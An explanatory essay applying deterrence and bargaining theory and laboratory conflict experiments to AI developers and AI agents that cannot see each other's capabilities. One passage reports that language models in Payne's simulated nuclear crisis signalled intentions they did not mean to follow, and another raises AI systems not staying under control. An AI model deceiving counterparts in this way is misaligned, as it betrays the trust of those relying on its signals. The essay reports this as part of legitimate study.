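# Deterrence and crisis behaviour among AI developers and AI agents that cannot see each other's capabilities

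## What are deterrence and crisis bargaining, and what is uncertain between AI rivals?

Deterrence is keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or be punished. Crisis bargaining is negotiation through offers, threats and limited force, in which either side can end the talks by fighting. Scholars developed both ideas mostly with states in mind, especially the nuclear powers of the Cold War. Some now apply them to the companies and governments that build frontier AI (the most capable current systems) and to AI systems that choose actions on their own.

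AI companies don't know what their competitors' unreleased models can do, and governments don't know how close foreign projects are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as very competent people. Theories of deterrence and bargaining predict when such uncertainty leads rivals to hold back and when it leads them to race, threaten or strike first. These predictions may not transfer to AI companies or language models, because both differ from nuclear states.

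### Denial, punishment and credibility

A state deters by denial when it makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops on a border to stop an invasion. It deters by punishment when it threatens a wider penalty, such as nuclear escalation or economic sanctions. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021), a review of the field, reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An attacker can see the troops in its path, but it may doubt that the defender will order a punishment that puts the defender at risk too.

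A threat is credible when the rival believes that the threatening side has both the capability to carry it out and the resolve to do so, where resolve means how much loss a party will accept rather than give way. Mazarr treats the rival's perception as the dominant variable, and he points to Japan in 1941, whose leaders convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States. Clarity matters too. In Korea in 1950 and in Iraq in 1990, the United States never said plainly what it would fight over, and two motivated aggressors concluded that they could get away with a quick seizure. Freedman, in the same volume, adds that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines (stated limits whose crossing is meant to bring a response) that are established over time and tied to vital interests.

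A deterrent also works only if the adversary knows about it. Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, illustrates this with the film *Dr Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a device that will trigger global annihilation in response to any attack, but it does not deter anyone because the Soviets keep it secret.

Secrecy causes similar problems for AI projects. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller groups the ways a state can avert an attack on its project into three types. It can harden and conceal its facilities, which is denial. It can threaten retaliation, which is punishment, although a victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to retaliate against. Or it can offer reassurance and rewards that make attacking less attractive than leaving the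 project alone. Concealment helps with denial but makes reassurance harder, since a rival that cannot see a project has little reason to feel reassured about it.

### A bargain that beats fighting

Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from the fight without those losses, yet wars still happen. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made this puzzle precise with a simple model that much later work builds on.

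Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both sides do better than fighting with any split that gives A between 50 and 70, since B then gets more than 30. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are A's and B's costs of fighting, this bargaining range runs from 100*p* − *a* to 100*p* + *b*, so its width is the total cost of the fight.

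The same arithmetic applies to deterrence. Suppose A holds 45 today and B refuses to give it more. An attack is worth 50 to A, so A attacks. B could deter A by denial, strengthening its defences until A's chance of winning falls to 0.5 and the attack is worth only 40. Or B could threaten a punishment that would reduce A's payoff by another 10. That also lowers the value of attacking to 40, but only if A is certain the punishment will come. The less credible A finds the threat, the less it deters. If A sees a one in four chance of punishment, the threat subtracts only 2.5, so the attack is worth 47.5 and A still attacks.

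The model assumes that the parties can divide the prize or compensate each other for it, that they don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that there is some true probability that A would win. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is especially strong. He allows that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle, but finds this less convincing than his other explanations, because rivals can usually add side payments or link several issues. The logic also applies outside war, and Fearon notes that economists explain in exactly the same way why some lawsuits go to trial. The model fits a commercial race between AI companies less well, because a race can begin without anyone breaking off talks, and each company may gain something from racing even if it loses.

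### Why rivals fight anyway

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects a fight to be worth 80 − 10 = 70, so it demands at least 70. B expects to win with probability 0.6, which makes a fight worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B, so it will concede at most 50. No split satisfies both. Disagreement rules out a deal only when the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the total cost of fighting. Here the first figure is 40 and the second is 20. If fighting had cost each side 25, A would have settled for 55 and B would have conceded up to 65, so they could have struck a deal despite their optimism.

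Fearon measures the cost of fighting relative to what is at stake, so raising the prize has the same effect as lowering that cost. If the prize rises to 1,000 while the costs stay at 10 each and A's chance of winning is again 0.6, the acceptable deals run only from 590 to 610. A disagreement of more than 2 percentage points about A's chance now rules out every deal, where before it took more than 20. Some writers think the first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could dominate every other state, which would be a prize of this kind. Fearon is doubtful, and argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear attack on its cities. If he is right, war between nuclear powers stays ruinous and the range of deals stays wide.

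Fearon's first cause of war is private information, which is what one side knows about its own capability or resolve and the other doesn't, combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Together these can stop rivals from settling a disagreement about their strength by sharing what they know. A weak party gets a better deal by looking strong, and a strong party may hide its strength because disclosure would spoil its plans. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan could not resolve the disagreement by talking, since Russia had no reason to believe its boasts and a detailed explanation would have given away the plan of attack. In the model, announcements with no downside for the sender fail for the same reason. If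 some statement by B made A demand less, every type of B would make it, and A would learn nothing from it. Only a costly signal is informative, meaning an act with enough downside for the sender that a party of another type would not take it.

Uncertainty about resolve can lead to a fight even when both sides agree on who would win. With the original numbers, suppose A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 10 (probability 0.4) or 30 (probability 0.6). If A demands 70, either type of B accepts. If A demands 90, the higher-cost type gives in and the lower-cost type fights, so A can expect 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. A therefore does better on average by demanding 90, even though it knows this carries a 40% risk of war. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, in which a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side making it.

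Whether rivals can find a peaceful compromise depends partly on which of these facts is hidden. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal models, shows that if only costs and values are private, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to military strength (60 to 40 in this example), and each party will prefer it to fighting, whatever its costs and values. If strength itself is private, no such split may exist. A strong party must receive a large share before it will settle, and weak parties will pretend to be strong unless demanding more carries some risk of war. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee peace, even with binding treaties. A compromise may still be possible if the costs of war are high enough, because even the strongest possible party may then prefer an average share to a fight. Much of the secrecy between AI rivals concerns capability, which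 makes a peaceful compromise harder to guarantee than if only costs and values were hidden.

Fearon's other cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. One source is an advantage to striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks by surprise but only 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to keep the peace and B will concede at most 55, so whatever split they agree on, at least one of them would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking first. A pre-emptive strike is an attack made because the other side is expected to attack soon. A preventive strike is an attack made now because the other side is expected to be stronger later and to reopen the bargain then.

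Writers on AI often confuse pre-emptive war with preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to AI and warns of "pre-emptive war" to stop an adversary from reaching superintelligence. By the definitions above, that war would be preventive. The distinction matters because better protection against surprise attack would ease a pre-emptive crisis but would do little to reduce fear of a rival's future power.

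The security dilemma is related to both. Steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, even when neither wants conflict. Fearon objects that this alone doesn't explain a war, because it doesn't explain why frightened states don't bargain their way out. Baliga and Sjöström give one answer, using a version of their model with a first-strike advantage. A small chance that the opponent is a committed aggressor makes the more nervous peaceful players attack, which gives the calmer ones reason to attack as well. Under some conditions everyone attacks, although every player would have preferred mutual restraint to that outcome.

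All of this assumes that the parties calculate well. Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited attention, calculation or foresight, which makes choices depart from the best response in systematic ways. On a strict definition, rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If two sets of analysts study the same facts and disagree because the world is complicated, Fearon counts that as bounded rationality, not private information. AI makes such disagreement likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. Disclosure would remove private information, but two governments that shared every test result could still disagree about what the results mean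 for the balance of power.

### Developers, agents and what each may not know

The rivals may be developers or agents, and evidence about one kind of actor is not evidence about the other. A developer is a company, or a state and the projects it backs, that builds frontier AI. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over several steps towards a goal. Developers are organisations of people, so experiments on human subjects provide some evidence about them, although a board or a ministry may decide differently from a student in a laboratory. Researchers can test agents directly and cheaply by running the same simulated crisis hundreds of times, but results from one model may not hold for its successor.

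Developers and agents may both be unsure of a rival's present capability. According to the LessWrong essay, a developer can get a fair idea of the size of a rival's data centre from satellite images and public records, but the algorithms running inside are much harder to make out, especially when the rival keeps its best models for internal use. Spies in the leading project would reduce this uncertainty. Wärneryd distinguishes hidden actions, which are what a rival does unseen, from hidden attributes, which are unknown facts about what the rival is. An undetected training run is a hidden action and the resulting model's ability is a hidden attribute, so a developer that discovered the run would still have to guess the ability. An agent facing another agent may not know which model it is dealing with, or what tools and computing power that model has.

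A rival's speed of progress is a separate unknown, and possibly a worse one. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI systems that help build their successors could shift the balance of power very quickly, so a correct estimate today may be useless in six months. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for acting. AI agents face a similar uncertainty, because an opponent may have new tools or run on a newer model the next time they meet.

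Rivals can also be uncertain about each other's intentions. In classical models, the uncertainty is usually about whether a defender would fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts these models to cover uncertainty about whether a state that won a decisive lead in AI would use it to violate its rival's sovereignty. The leading state knows whether it would, but its rival doesn't and must decide whether to attack before the lead becomes decisive. AI agents can hide their intentions too. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models playing opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis signalled intentions that they did not mean to follow.

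The last unknown is how a developer's own system will behave. Japan in 1904 knew its own army better than Russia did, and the standard models assume that each side knows its own strength. A developer may not know whether its system will work as intended or stay under control, which is one of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race. Nobody has this information, so it isn't private information in Fearon's sense and nobody can disclose it. An honest developer could mislead its rivals by being wrong about its own system. Agents face a similar difficulty. Payne's models assessed their own strategic abilities before deciding how to act, but a plausible self-assessment in a game is weak evidence that an agent can foresee its own failures.

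### When a pattern carries over

A pattern carries over from one kind of actor to another in a weak sense if the effect has the same direction in both, and in a strong sense if it also has a similar size. For example, people in an experiment might fight in 20% of games when they can see each other's strength and in 40% when they cannot. If hiding strength raises the rate among AI agents from 20% to 22%, only the direction carries over, whereas if it raises the rate from 20% to 41%, the size does too.

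People and agents might still fight for different reasons. People in the experiment might fight because their estimates of who would win diverge, as in the worked example above. Agents might fight because they learned from human writing that leaders in a crisis stand firm. Rendall and colleagues cite a similar worry about military AI, that training on human data will build the biases of states and designers into weapons. A researcher could test these explanations by giving both agents the same correct estimate of who would win. If the extra fighting stops, diverging estimates were probably the cause. If it continues, it has another cause, and a remedy that works on people, such as sharing information about strength, may not work on agents. So anyone claiming that a result carries over from people to agents has to show separately that the effect has the same direction, a similar size and the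 same cause. The same standards apply to carrying results over from laboratory subjects to developers, but they are hard to check there because nobody can rerun a real crisis with one fact changed.

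## How do people behave when they cannot see a rival's strength?

Economists study simplified conflicts in the laboratory by paying volunteers, usually students, according to how a game turns out. They change one condition for some players and compare how often each group fights. When experimenters hid each side's weapons from the other in an arms race game, attacks became much rarer. In a different game, players who could not see each other's strength chose to fight less often than theory predicts, although most pairs still ended up fighting.

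### Striking out of fear

Abbink and de Haan (2014) designed the first-strike game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* to separate fear from other motives for attacking. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything it has earned, earns much less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker. The attacker gains no money, so two players who care only about money, and know this about each other, would never attack. Yet fear led up to 80% of subjects to attack, according to the summary in Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), *Arms Races and Conflict*.

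Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to distinguish spite, fear of spite and trust. Players showed no pure spite but strongly feared it in others, so they were protecting themselves against a threat that was largely absent. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a similar result from 176 participants in a related game, where an attacker gives up a small amount to make the opponent lose more. People attacked out of fear rather than spite, and it made no difference whether the opponent belonged to their own group.

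In Baliga and Sjöström's model of the security dilemma, a small chance of meeting a committed aggressor can lead everyone to attack. The first-strike game suggests that this can happen even when no such aggressor exists, as long as people suspect that one might.

### An arms race with visible and hidden weapons

The first-strike game has no weapons, so a player cannot deter the other by being strong. Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons in a 2021 paper in *The Economic Journal*. They paired 228 Monash University undergraduates for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, both players choose a lottery that pays between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40. Each can also buy one weapon for AU$1, which works from the next round, and can strike the other player for AU$1.50. The last round allows only strikes, so that weapons bought in round 12 can take effect.

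A strike succeeds only if the attacker has more weapons than its target. If the attacker has fewer, it destroys only itself, and if they have the same number, the strike destroys both players. A destroyed player loses all its lottery earnings so far, receives only 10% of its later winnings, and can't strike again. The instructions avoided military language and called the weapons "tokens".

Standard theory predicts that nobody will strike or arm. In round 13, the last round, a strike costs AU$1.50 and earns nothing, so a player who wants only money won't strike. Both players can foresee this in round 12, so neither needs a weapon for round 13, and neither has a reason to strike in round 12. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, whether or not the players can see each other's weapons, and whether or not one starts ahead.

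But this reasoning fails if a player has even a little doubt about its rival. Suppose the lotteries pay AU$2.50 a round and a player has more weapons than its rival after six rounds. Being struck around then would cost it the AU$15 it has earned and 90% of the AU$15 still to come, or AU$28.50 in total. If it thinks the chance of a strike is more than about 5%, it is worth paying AU$1.50 to remove the danger.

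Abbink and colleagues compared four versions of the game. In the first, both players started with no weapons and could always see each other's total. The second was the same, except that players could not see each other's total. In the third, players could again see each other's total, but one started with half a weapon, so the two could never be exactly equal. The fourth added trade to this unequal version. The table shows how often someone struck and how much the average player spent on weapons.

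| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Spending, all pairs | Spending, pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible weapons | 29 | 44.8% | AU$7.22 | AU$10.38 |
| Hidden weapons | 29 | 10.3% | AU$7.60 | AU$7.96 |
| One player starts ahead | 30 | 70.0% | AU$2.43 | AU$3.17 |
| One player starts ahead, with trade | 26 | 26.9% | AU$3.27 | AU$3.63 |

### Why hiding weapons prevented strikes

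With visible weapons, players struck when they could see that they were ahead. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a weapon every round, so neither ever led and nobody struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead. Nine of these players struck as soon as they led by one weapon, and in four more pairs a player struck later.

When the experimenters hid the totals, 16 pairs had unequal arsenals at some point, and all 16 stayed at peace. The player who was ahead had no way to know it. A player struck in only three pairs, and each strike destroyed both players. One of the three attackers said afterwards that the strike had been a mistake.

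The earlier example helps explain this. When weapons are hidden, an attacker also risks finding that its rival has at least as many, in which case the attacker loses the AU$28.50. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of that, it should strike only if it puts the chance of being struck above about 35%, instead of 5%. Its rival faces the same risk, so the attacker has less reason to expect an attack.

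The deterrent effect of uncertainty about a rival's weapons depends on the penalty for a failed strike, which is ruinous in the game. If a failed strike cost only the AU$1.50, that uncertainty would deter much less. A developer that tries to sabotage a competitor and fails might lose very little, particularly if nobody can trace the attempt, so the competitor's secrecy might not deter sabotage.

The players in the game also had nothing to gain from winning. In Fearon's model, hidden strength causes wars because each side demands more of the prize than the other will concede. Without a prize, Abbink and colleagues' experiment provides evidence about attacks made from fear but little about failed bargains. They also imposed secrecy on both players, so they did not test whether players would choose to hide their arms. A player with a large arsenal might prefer to show it.

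### Why hiding weapons did not save money

People spent almost the same on average when weapons were hidden (AU$7.60) as when they were visible (AU$7.22), even though a hidden weapon doesn't discourage a rival that is unaware of it. Abbink and colleagues conclude that people armed mainly for insurance, since a hidden weapon can still save its owner if the rival attacks with fewer weapons. In a survey after the game, 82% of those who had bought weapons in these two versions said they did so to avoid being struck, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike someone.

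Seeing a rival's weapons may well encourage people to arm, with early strikes masking the effect in the overall average. Among pairs that never fought, players spent AU$10.38 with visible weapons and AU$7.96 with hidden ones. But six of the 13 strikes with visible weapons came in round 2, which ended the arms race before the players had spent much. Abbink and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the pairs that stayed peaceful under each rule may have been different kinds of people.

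### Unequal rivals and trade

Starting one player half a weapon ahead raised the share of pairs with a strike to 70%. Nine of the advantaged players struck in the first round. It would have been cheaper to buy one weapon for AU$1, watch the rival, and strike only if it started to arm. In four pairs the advantaged player did neither, and the rival overtook it and eventually struck.

Small leads were more dangerous than large ones. In 15 of the 21 pairs with a strike, the players were only half a weapon apart when it happened, so the weaker player could have taken the lead with a single purchase. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. A player who attacks because a rival might soon overtake them has a preventive motive. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) and *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) test this motive separately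 by changing players' power or prospects over time.

In the version with trade, players could also divide AU$7 in each round. If they agreed on a split within 60 seconds, each took their share. Otherwise, they received only their lottery winnings. The share of pairs in which a player struck fell from 70% to 26.9%, because an attacker gave up all future trade. In the peaceful pairs, bargaining failed in only four of 228 attempts, and nearly 90% of the outcomes were equal splits. Players with more weapons got hardly any more money.

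Trade did not significantly change spending on weapons, though. Some players split the money evenly with their partner every round but kept arming against them. Abbink and colleagues tested trade only between unequal players with visible weapons, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining trade with secrecy would have reduced strikes further.

### When theory says everyone should fight

People attack more than theory predicts in the arms race, but *The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008) reports a different game in which they fight less than it predicts. Two players each draw a random strength between 1 and 100, see only their own, and choose whether to fight or retreat. If either fights, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets 0. If both retreat, each gets a fixed compromise payoff. The experiment had 56 Princeton students, and this payoff was 0.50 for half of them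 and 0.39 for the other half. One of the paper's examples is two firms that can either share a market or start a research race that the stronger firm will probably win.

A player's choice to retreat matters only if the rival retreats too, and a rival that retreats is probably weak, so even a player of middling strength does better by fighting. Suppose everyone below 50 retreats and compromise yields 0.39. A player with strength 45 would beat about 90% of the rivals who retreat, and a player with strength 20 would beat about 40% of them, so both should fight. Once everyone above 20 fights, the rivals who retreat are all weaker than 20, and a player with strength 8 does better by fighting. The threshold keeps falling until everyone fights. Carrillo and Palfrey prove that in equilibrium a fight is certain, whether the players choose at the same time or one after the other.

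The proof relies on the compromise being fixed. In Fearon's model A could offer B a larger share, but here a strong player can't ask for more than a weak one, so it can benefit from its strength only by fighting. Fights in this experiment also destroyed nothing, so when the compromise payoff was 0.39, the two players together earned more by fighting. The game is therefore a poor model of a ruinous war and a better one of commercial competition.

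People chose to fight 56% of the time when the payoff from compromise was 0.50 and 64% of the time when it was 0.39. Because one fighter is enough to cause a conflict, the share of pairs that fought was much higher. Even in the most peaceful sessions, both players retreated in only about a quarter of the matches.

Nearly everyone retreated below a personal threshold of strength and fought above it. The typical threshold was between 36 and 46, depending on the version of the game. Given how the others played, the best threshold was between 15 and 26. About 73% of the thresholds were at least 5 points too high, and 40 rounds of practice did little to correct this. Players seem to have understood that they should fight when strong, but not how weak a retreating rival was likely to be.

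When players moved in turn, those who had seen the rival retreat fought somewhat more often than those who moved first, although the difference was only marginally significant after controlling for strength. This is evidence against reciprocity as an explanation for the extra peace, because players returning a favour would fight less after seeing the rival retreat.

Other experiments find that people reason better about what they have seen than about what they must imagine. *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021) studied games in which one player knows something that the other could infer from the first player's choices. More people drew the inference once the experimenters removed uncertainty about how the other player would act. Abbink's survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* describes a game by Carter and Anderton in which a defender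 invests in fortifications and an attacker then responds. Attackers, who could see the fortifications, made the best possible choice 86.3% of the time, compared with 64.8% for defenders, who had to guess what the attacker would do.

### A model of players who make mistakes

Theory predicts that players will never strike in the arms race and always fight in the compromise game. Because both predictions are extremes, any mistakes will produce more conflict than predicted in the first game and less in the second. This doesn't prove that mistakes explain the whole difference, but it means we can't describe people simply as more or less aggressive than theory predicts.

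Quantal response equilibrium is a model in which players choose better options more often but not always, and expect the same of others. In its most common form, called logit, the probability *p* that a player fights satisfies

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = λ(*F* − *R*)

where *F* and *R* are the player's expected payoffs from fighting and retreating. The number λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. If λ is zero the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows without limit the player almost never makes a mistake and the model approaches standard theory. What makes this an equilibrium is that each player works out *F* and *R* knowing that its rival makes mistakes too.

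Suppose the players in a compromise game are either weak or strong, with equal probability. Winning pays 100, losing pays 0 and compromise pays 40. If two equally strong players fight, each wins half the time. If players make no mistakes, a fight is certain. If they do make mistakes, with λ at 0.1, strong players choose to fight 84% of the time and weak players 48%.

These figures are consistent with each other. The rival is weak and retreats with probability 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26, and is strong and retreats with probability 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. By fighting, a strong player gains 60 points when a weak rival retreats and 10 when a strong rival retreats, which averages about 16 points over all matches. Putting 16 into the formula gives about an 84% chance of fighting. A weak player gains 10 points when a weak rival retreats but loses 40 when a strong rival retreats, which averages slightly less than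 zero, so it fights slightly less than half the time. Weak players have a reason to retreat only because strong players sometimes retreat by mistake.

Carrillo and Palfrey fitted this quantal response model to their data, assuming that players make mistakes in choosing their thresholds. It reproduced the main patterns, in which fighting was more common among strong players and when compromise paid less. Two alternatives, based on levels of strategic sophistication and on mistaken beliefs, could not by themselves explain why second movers fought more. Quantal response can, because a first mover's choice matters only if the second mover retreats, so the first mover loses less from its mistakes on average.

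The best-fitting model combined quantal response, which allows for random error, with mistaken beliefs, in which players underestimate how much a rival's choice reveals about its strength. The estimate was 0.85 on a scale from 0 (players draw the full inference) to 1 (they draw none). This suggests that the extra peace in this game came not only from random error but also from a systematic mistake about what a rival's retreat reveals about its strength.

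### Fighting when both sides know the odds

An experiment at the University of Virginia applied quantal response to bargaining under unequal power. Both players knew the odds of winning a fight, so the experiment shows how much conflict occurs without secrecy. The 144 students bargained in pairs over $10. The first player made a demand, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer over a reduced sum of $9. The first player then either accepted the counteroffer or fought for the $9, which cost each side $2. The first player's chance of winning was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

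Theory predicts that the first player will demand $1, $3, $5 or $7 as its chance of winning rises, and that the pair will never fight. In practice, about a quarter of the pairs fought, and the rate was about the same however unequal their power was. First players demanded more when they were stronger, but weaker ones demanded much more than predicted, so demands rose less steeply with strength than they should have in theory.

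The researchers estimated λ as 1.11 in the last five rounds. At that level, a first player with an 80% chance of winning, for whom fighting is worth an average of 0.8 × 9 − 2 = $5.20, would still reject an offer of $6 about 29% of the time. Knowing this, the second player has reason to offer more than the bare minimum. This makes being refused less bad for a weak first player, so it can demand more at the start. The model therefore predicts high demands from weak players without assuming that anyone cares about fairness.

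However, the model predicted too little fighting. It predicted a conflict rate of 21% in the first five rounds, when the actual rate was close to 30%, and 18% in the last five, when the actual rate was 22%. The researchers suggest that some students may have enjoyed the gamble, or the chance to punish a partner who had refused their offer. The decline in conflict over the ten rounds is consistent with students making fewer mistakes, since the estimate of λ rose from 0.76 to 1.11.

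People also seem to reach agreement more often when fighting costs more. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) studied negotiations in which the disadvantaged side could escalate after a breakdown. They found fewer disagreements when escalation cost more, which agrees with Fearon's point that higher costs widen the range of deals both sides would accept. They also found more escalation when its outcome was riskier, although risk would not affect a player who cares only about average payoffs.

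### From students to organisations

These experiments are good at showing cause and effect. Students who could see each other's weapons came from the same population and played by the same rules as those who could not, so the fall from 44.8% to 10.3% is hard to attribute to anything except secrecy. Abbink points out that real wars differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single factor like this, but he also warns that people may behave differently outside an artificial setting.

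One experiment in his survey provides a partial check. He and Brandts had a majority group and a minority group negotiate over autonomy, with the option of fighting over independence. They ran it in Barcelona, where separatism was a live issue, and in Amsterdam, where it was not. In each city, some students read about an independence struggle and others read neutral instructions. Neither the city nor the wording significantly changed how often groups fought, though students in Barcelona invested less in the fight when the instructions were neutral. How often groups fought was therefore more consistent across these conditions than how much they invested, but all the participants were students.

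The stakes were also tiny. In the compromise game, winning a match paid 57 cents and losing paid 3 cents. If λ stays fixed, larger payoffs make mistakes rarer. Multiplying every payoff in the two-strength example by ten then makes strong players fight almost always and weak players fight 76% of the time. But λ may not stay fixed when the stakes become enormous, since fear and time pressure might make people's decisions worse. Even among the Princeton students, estimates of λ ranged from 9.3 to 20.8 across versions of one game, so a value estimated in a laboratory is a poor basis for predicting how often companies or states would fight.

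Unlike the students, companies and governments can talk, seek allies and reduce their arsenals. They can also gather partial intelligence about a rival, whereas the students saw either everything or nothing. They can try to prove peaceful intentions too, and Yoder and Haynes have studied such reassurance in a separate experiment. But each student decided alone, without a divided board or a general who wants a larger budget.

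Abbink and colleagues consider whether state leaders with expert advisers might reason well enough to reach the peaceful outcome that theory predicts. They think this is possible but fragile, because each side must also be confident that the other reasons well, and even slight doubt can change what a rational player does. Better reasoning would mean fewer strikes in the arms race game, but in the compromise game the players who reasoned best would fight more.

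## When does a rival's rapid progress make an early attack rational?

A state that expects a rival to overtake it may do better by fighting now than by accepting the terms the rival will set later, because the rival can't commit now to being generous once it is stronger. People in laboratory games respond strongly to this commitment problem, though less sharply than theory predicts. It is much less clear that a state would attack a superintelligence project for the same reason.

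### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. In each period it proposes a split, and the declining state either accepts or fights. War reduces each side's payoff by *c*, and the winner takes the current prize and any later one.

If the declining state fights at once, it wins both prizes with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 1.4 − *c*, where *c* is its loss from war. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.2, and a war in the second period is worth only 0.2 − *c*. The rising state has no reason to offer more than that in the second period. In the first period it can offer at most the whole prize, so peace gives the declining state no more than 1.2 − *c*, and the declining state attacks. Because *c* lowers both totals equally, raising it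 slightly doesn't prevent the attack.

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 0.7 in each period, since each would get what it expects from an early war without the losses of fighting. But in the second period, the rising state can cut that 0.7 to 0.2 − *c*, and the declining state can do no better by fighting. The rising state can add 0.3 to the declining state's 0.7 by giving up the whole first prize. The later shift in power takes away 0.5, leaving the declining state 0.2 short.

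The result depends on several assumptions. The table shows how far each one must change, with the others held fixed, before peace becomes possible. *c* is at most 0.2 in every row except the one on the cost of war.

| Assumption in the example | Change that restores peace |
|---|---|
| The rising state can't bind its later offer | It can guarantee 0.7 in each period |
| Its chance of winning rises to 0.8 | Its chance rises to 0.6 or less |
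| War is fairly cheap | War costs each side at least 0.4 |
| It can give away only the current prize | It can pay a further 0.2 in advance |
| It sets the terms in the second period | The declining state sets them, and *c* is at least 0.1 |
| The shift in power is certain | The chance of a shift is 60% or less |
| The second period matters as much as the first | It counts for no more than two-thirds as much, if *c* is 0.1 |
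| War settles both periods | War settles only the current one |

The cost of war, *c*, affects the decision to attack early only when it is large. When *c* is above 0.2, a war in the second period has negative value for the declining state, so the rising state can offer it zero. Peace is then worth 1 to the declining state and an early war is worth 1.4 − *c*, so attacking early is better only if *c* is below 0.4.

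The arithmetic applies to companies as well as states, and perhaps to people facing AI systems whose power is growing. But companies can often sign contracts that courts will enforce, or give each other shares. An established company that fears a rising competitor can buy part of it and so benefit from its later success. States have no court that can force a much stronger state to pay.

### Quek's experiment with broken promises

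Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, tested this logic on 70 Harvard students, who bargained in pairs over 10 points. Player A proposed a split, and player B could accept it or go to war. If B accepted, A confirmed the split in a second stage and B had another chance to fight. War gave each player 5 points in the first stage, but gave A 7 and B 3 in the second. Each player also lost 2 points if war occurred in either stage.

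In some rounds the computer enforced A's first proposal. In the others A could change it, and since B would get only 1 point from a late war, A had little reason to leave B much more than that. Pairs fought in 20% of games with enforcement and 59% without it. Halfway through, Quek switched the rule for everyone. Conflict rose from 22% to 67% among pairs that lost enforcement and fell from 63% to 25% among those that gained it.

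The details also match the theory. When players were free to break an agreement, 93% of those who reached the second stage with one broke it. Most players in B's position seem to have anticipated this, because 89% of the wars without enforcement took place in the first stage, while the two sides were still equally strong. The gap in conflict rates widened with practice, and in the last three of the ten rounds the rate averaged 6% with enforcement and 65% without it.

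Quek also varied what players knew. Half were told that their opponent's cost of war was 2, while the rest knew only that it was a whole number from 0 to 4. The conflict rate was almost the same in the two groups, at 40% and 39% respectively. With enforcement, it was 17% when players knew the cost and 23% when they didn't. Without enforcement, the rates were 63% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

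That is weak evidence that secrecy is harmless. Without enforcement, theory predicts war whatever the players know, so secrecy cannot make war more likely. With enforcement, secrecy was unlikely to cause many wars in this design because every player's actual cost was 2. A player who thinks all five possible costs are equally likely does best, on average, by demanding 6 or 7 points. An opponent with a cost of 2 gains by accepting a demand for 6 and loses nothing by accepting one for 7. The players also knew exactly how strong each side was, whereas AI rivals are often unsure of each other's capability.

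*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) examines the records of Japan's top-level conferences in 1941 to see whether real leaders reason this way. In July, Japanese leaders accepted that they might end up at war with the United States, but they discussed no specific plan to attack it. The American oil embargo began on 1 August. In September, according to minutes quoted in the paper, the head of Japan's planning board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. According to the conference papers, any concession would bring further American demands as Japan weakened.

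In this case the United States helped create the shift in power that made Japan want to fight early. Cutting a rival off from advanced AI chips could have a similar effect if the rival concluded it was about to fall permanently behind.

### How people treat a rising rival

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink and colleagues had students at Nanjing Audit University play a game closer to the two-period example. Each of the two stages had a prize of 10 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning a war fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second, and war cost each player 5 tokens. Unlike in the example, a war in the second stage reopened the division of both prizes.

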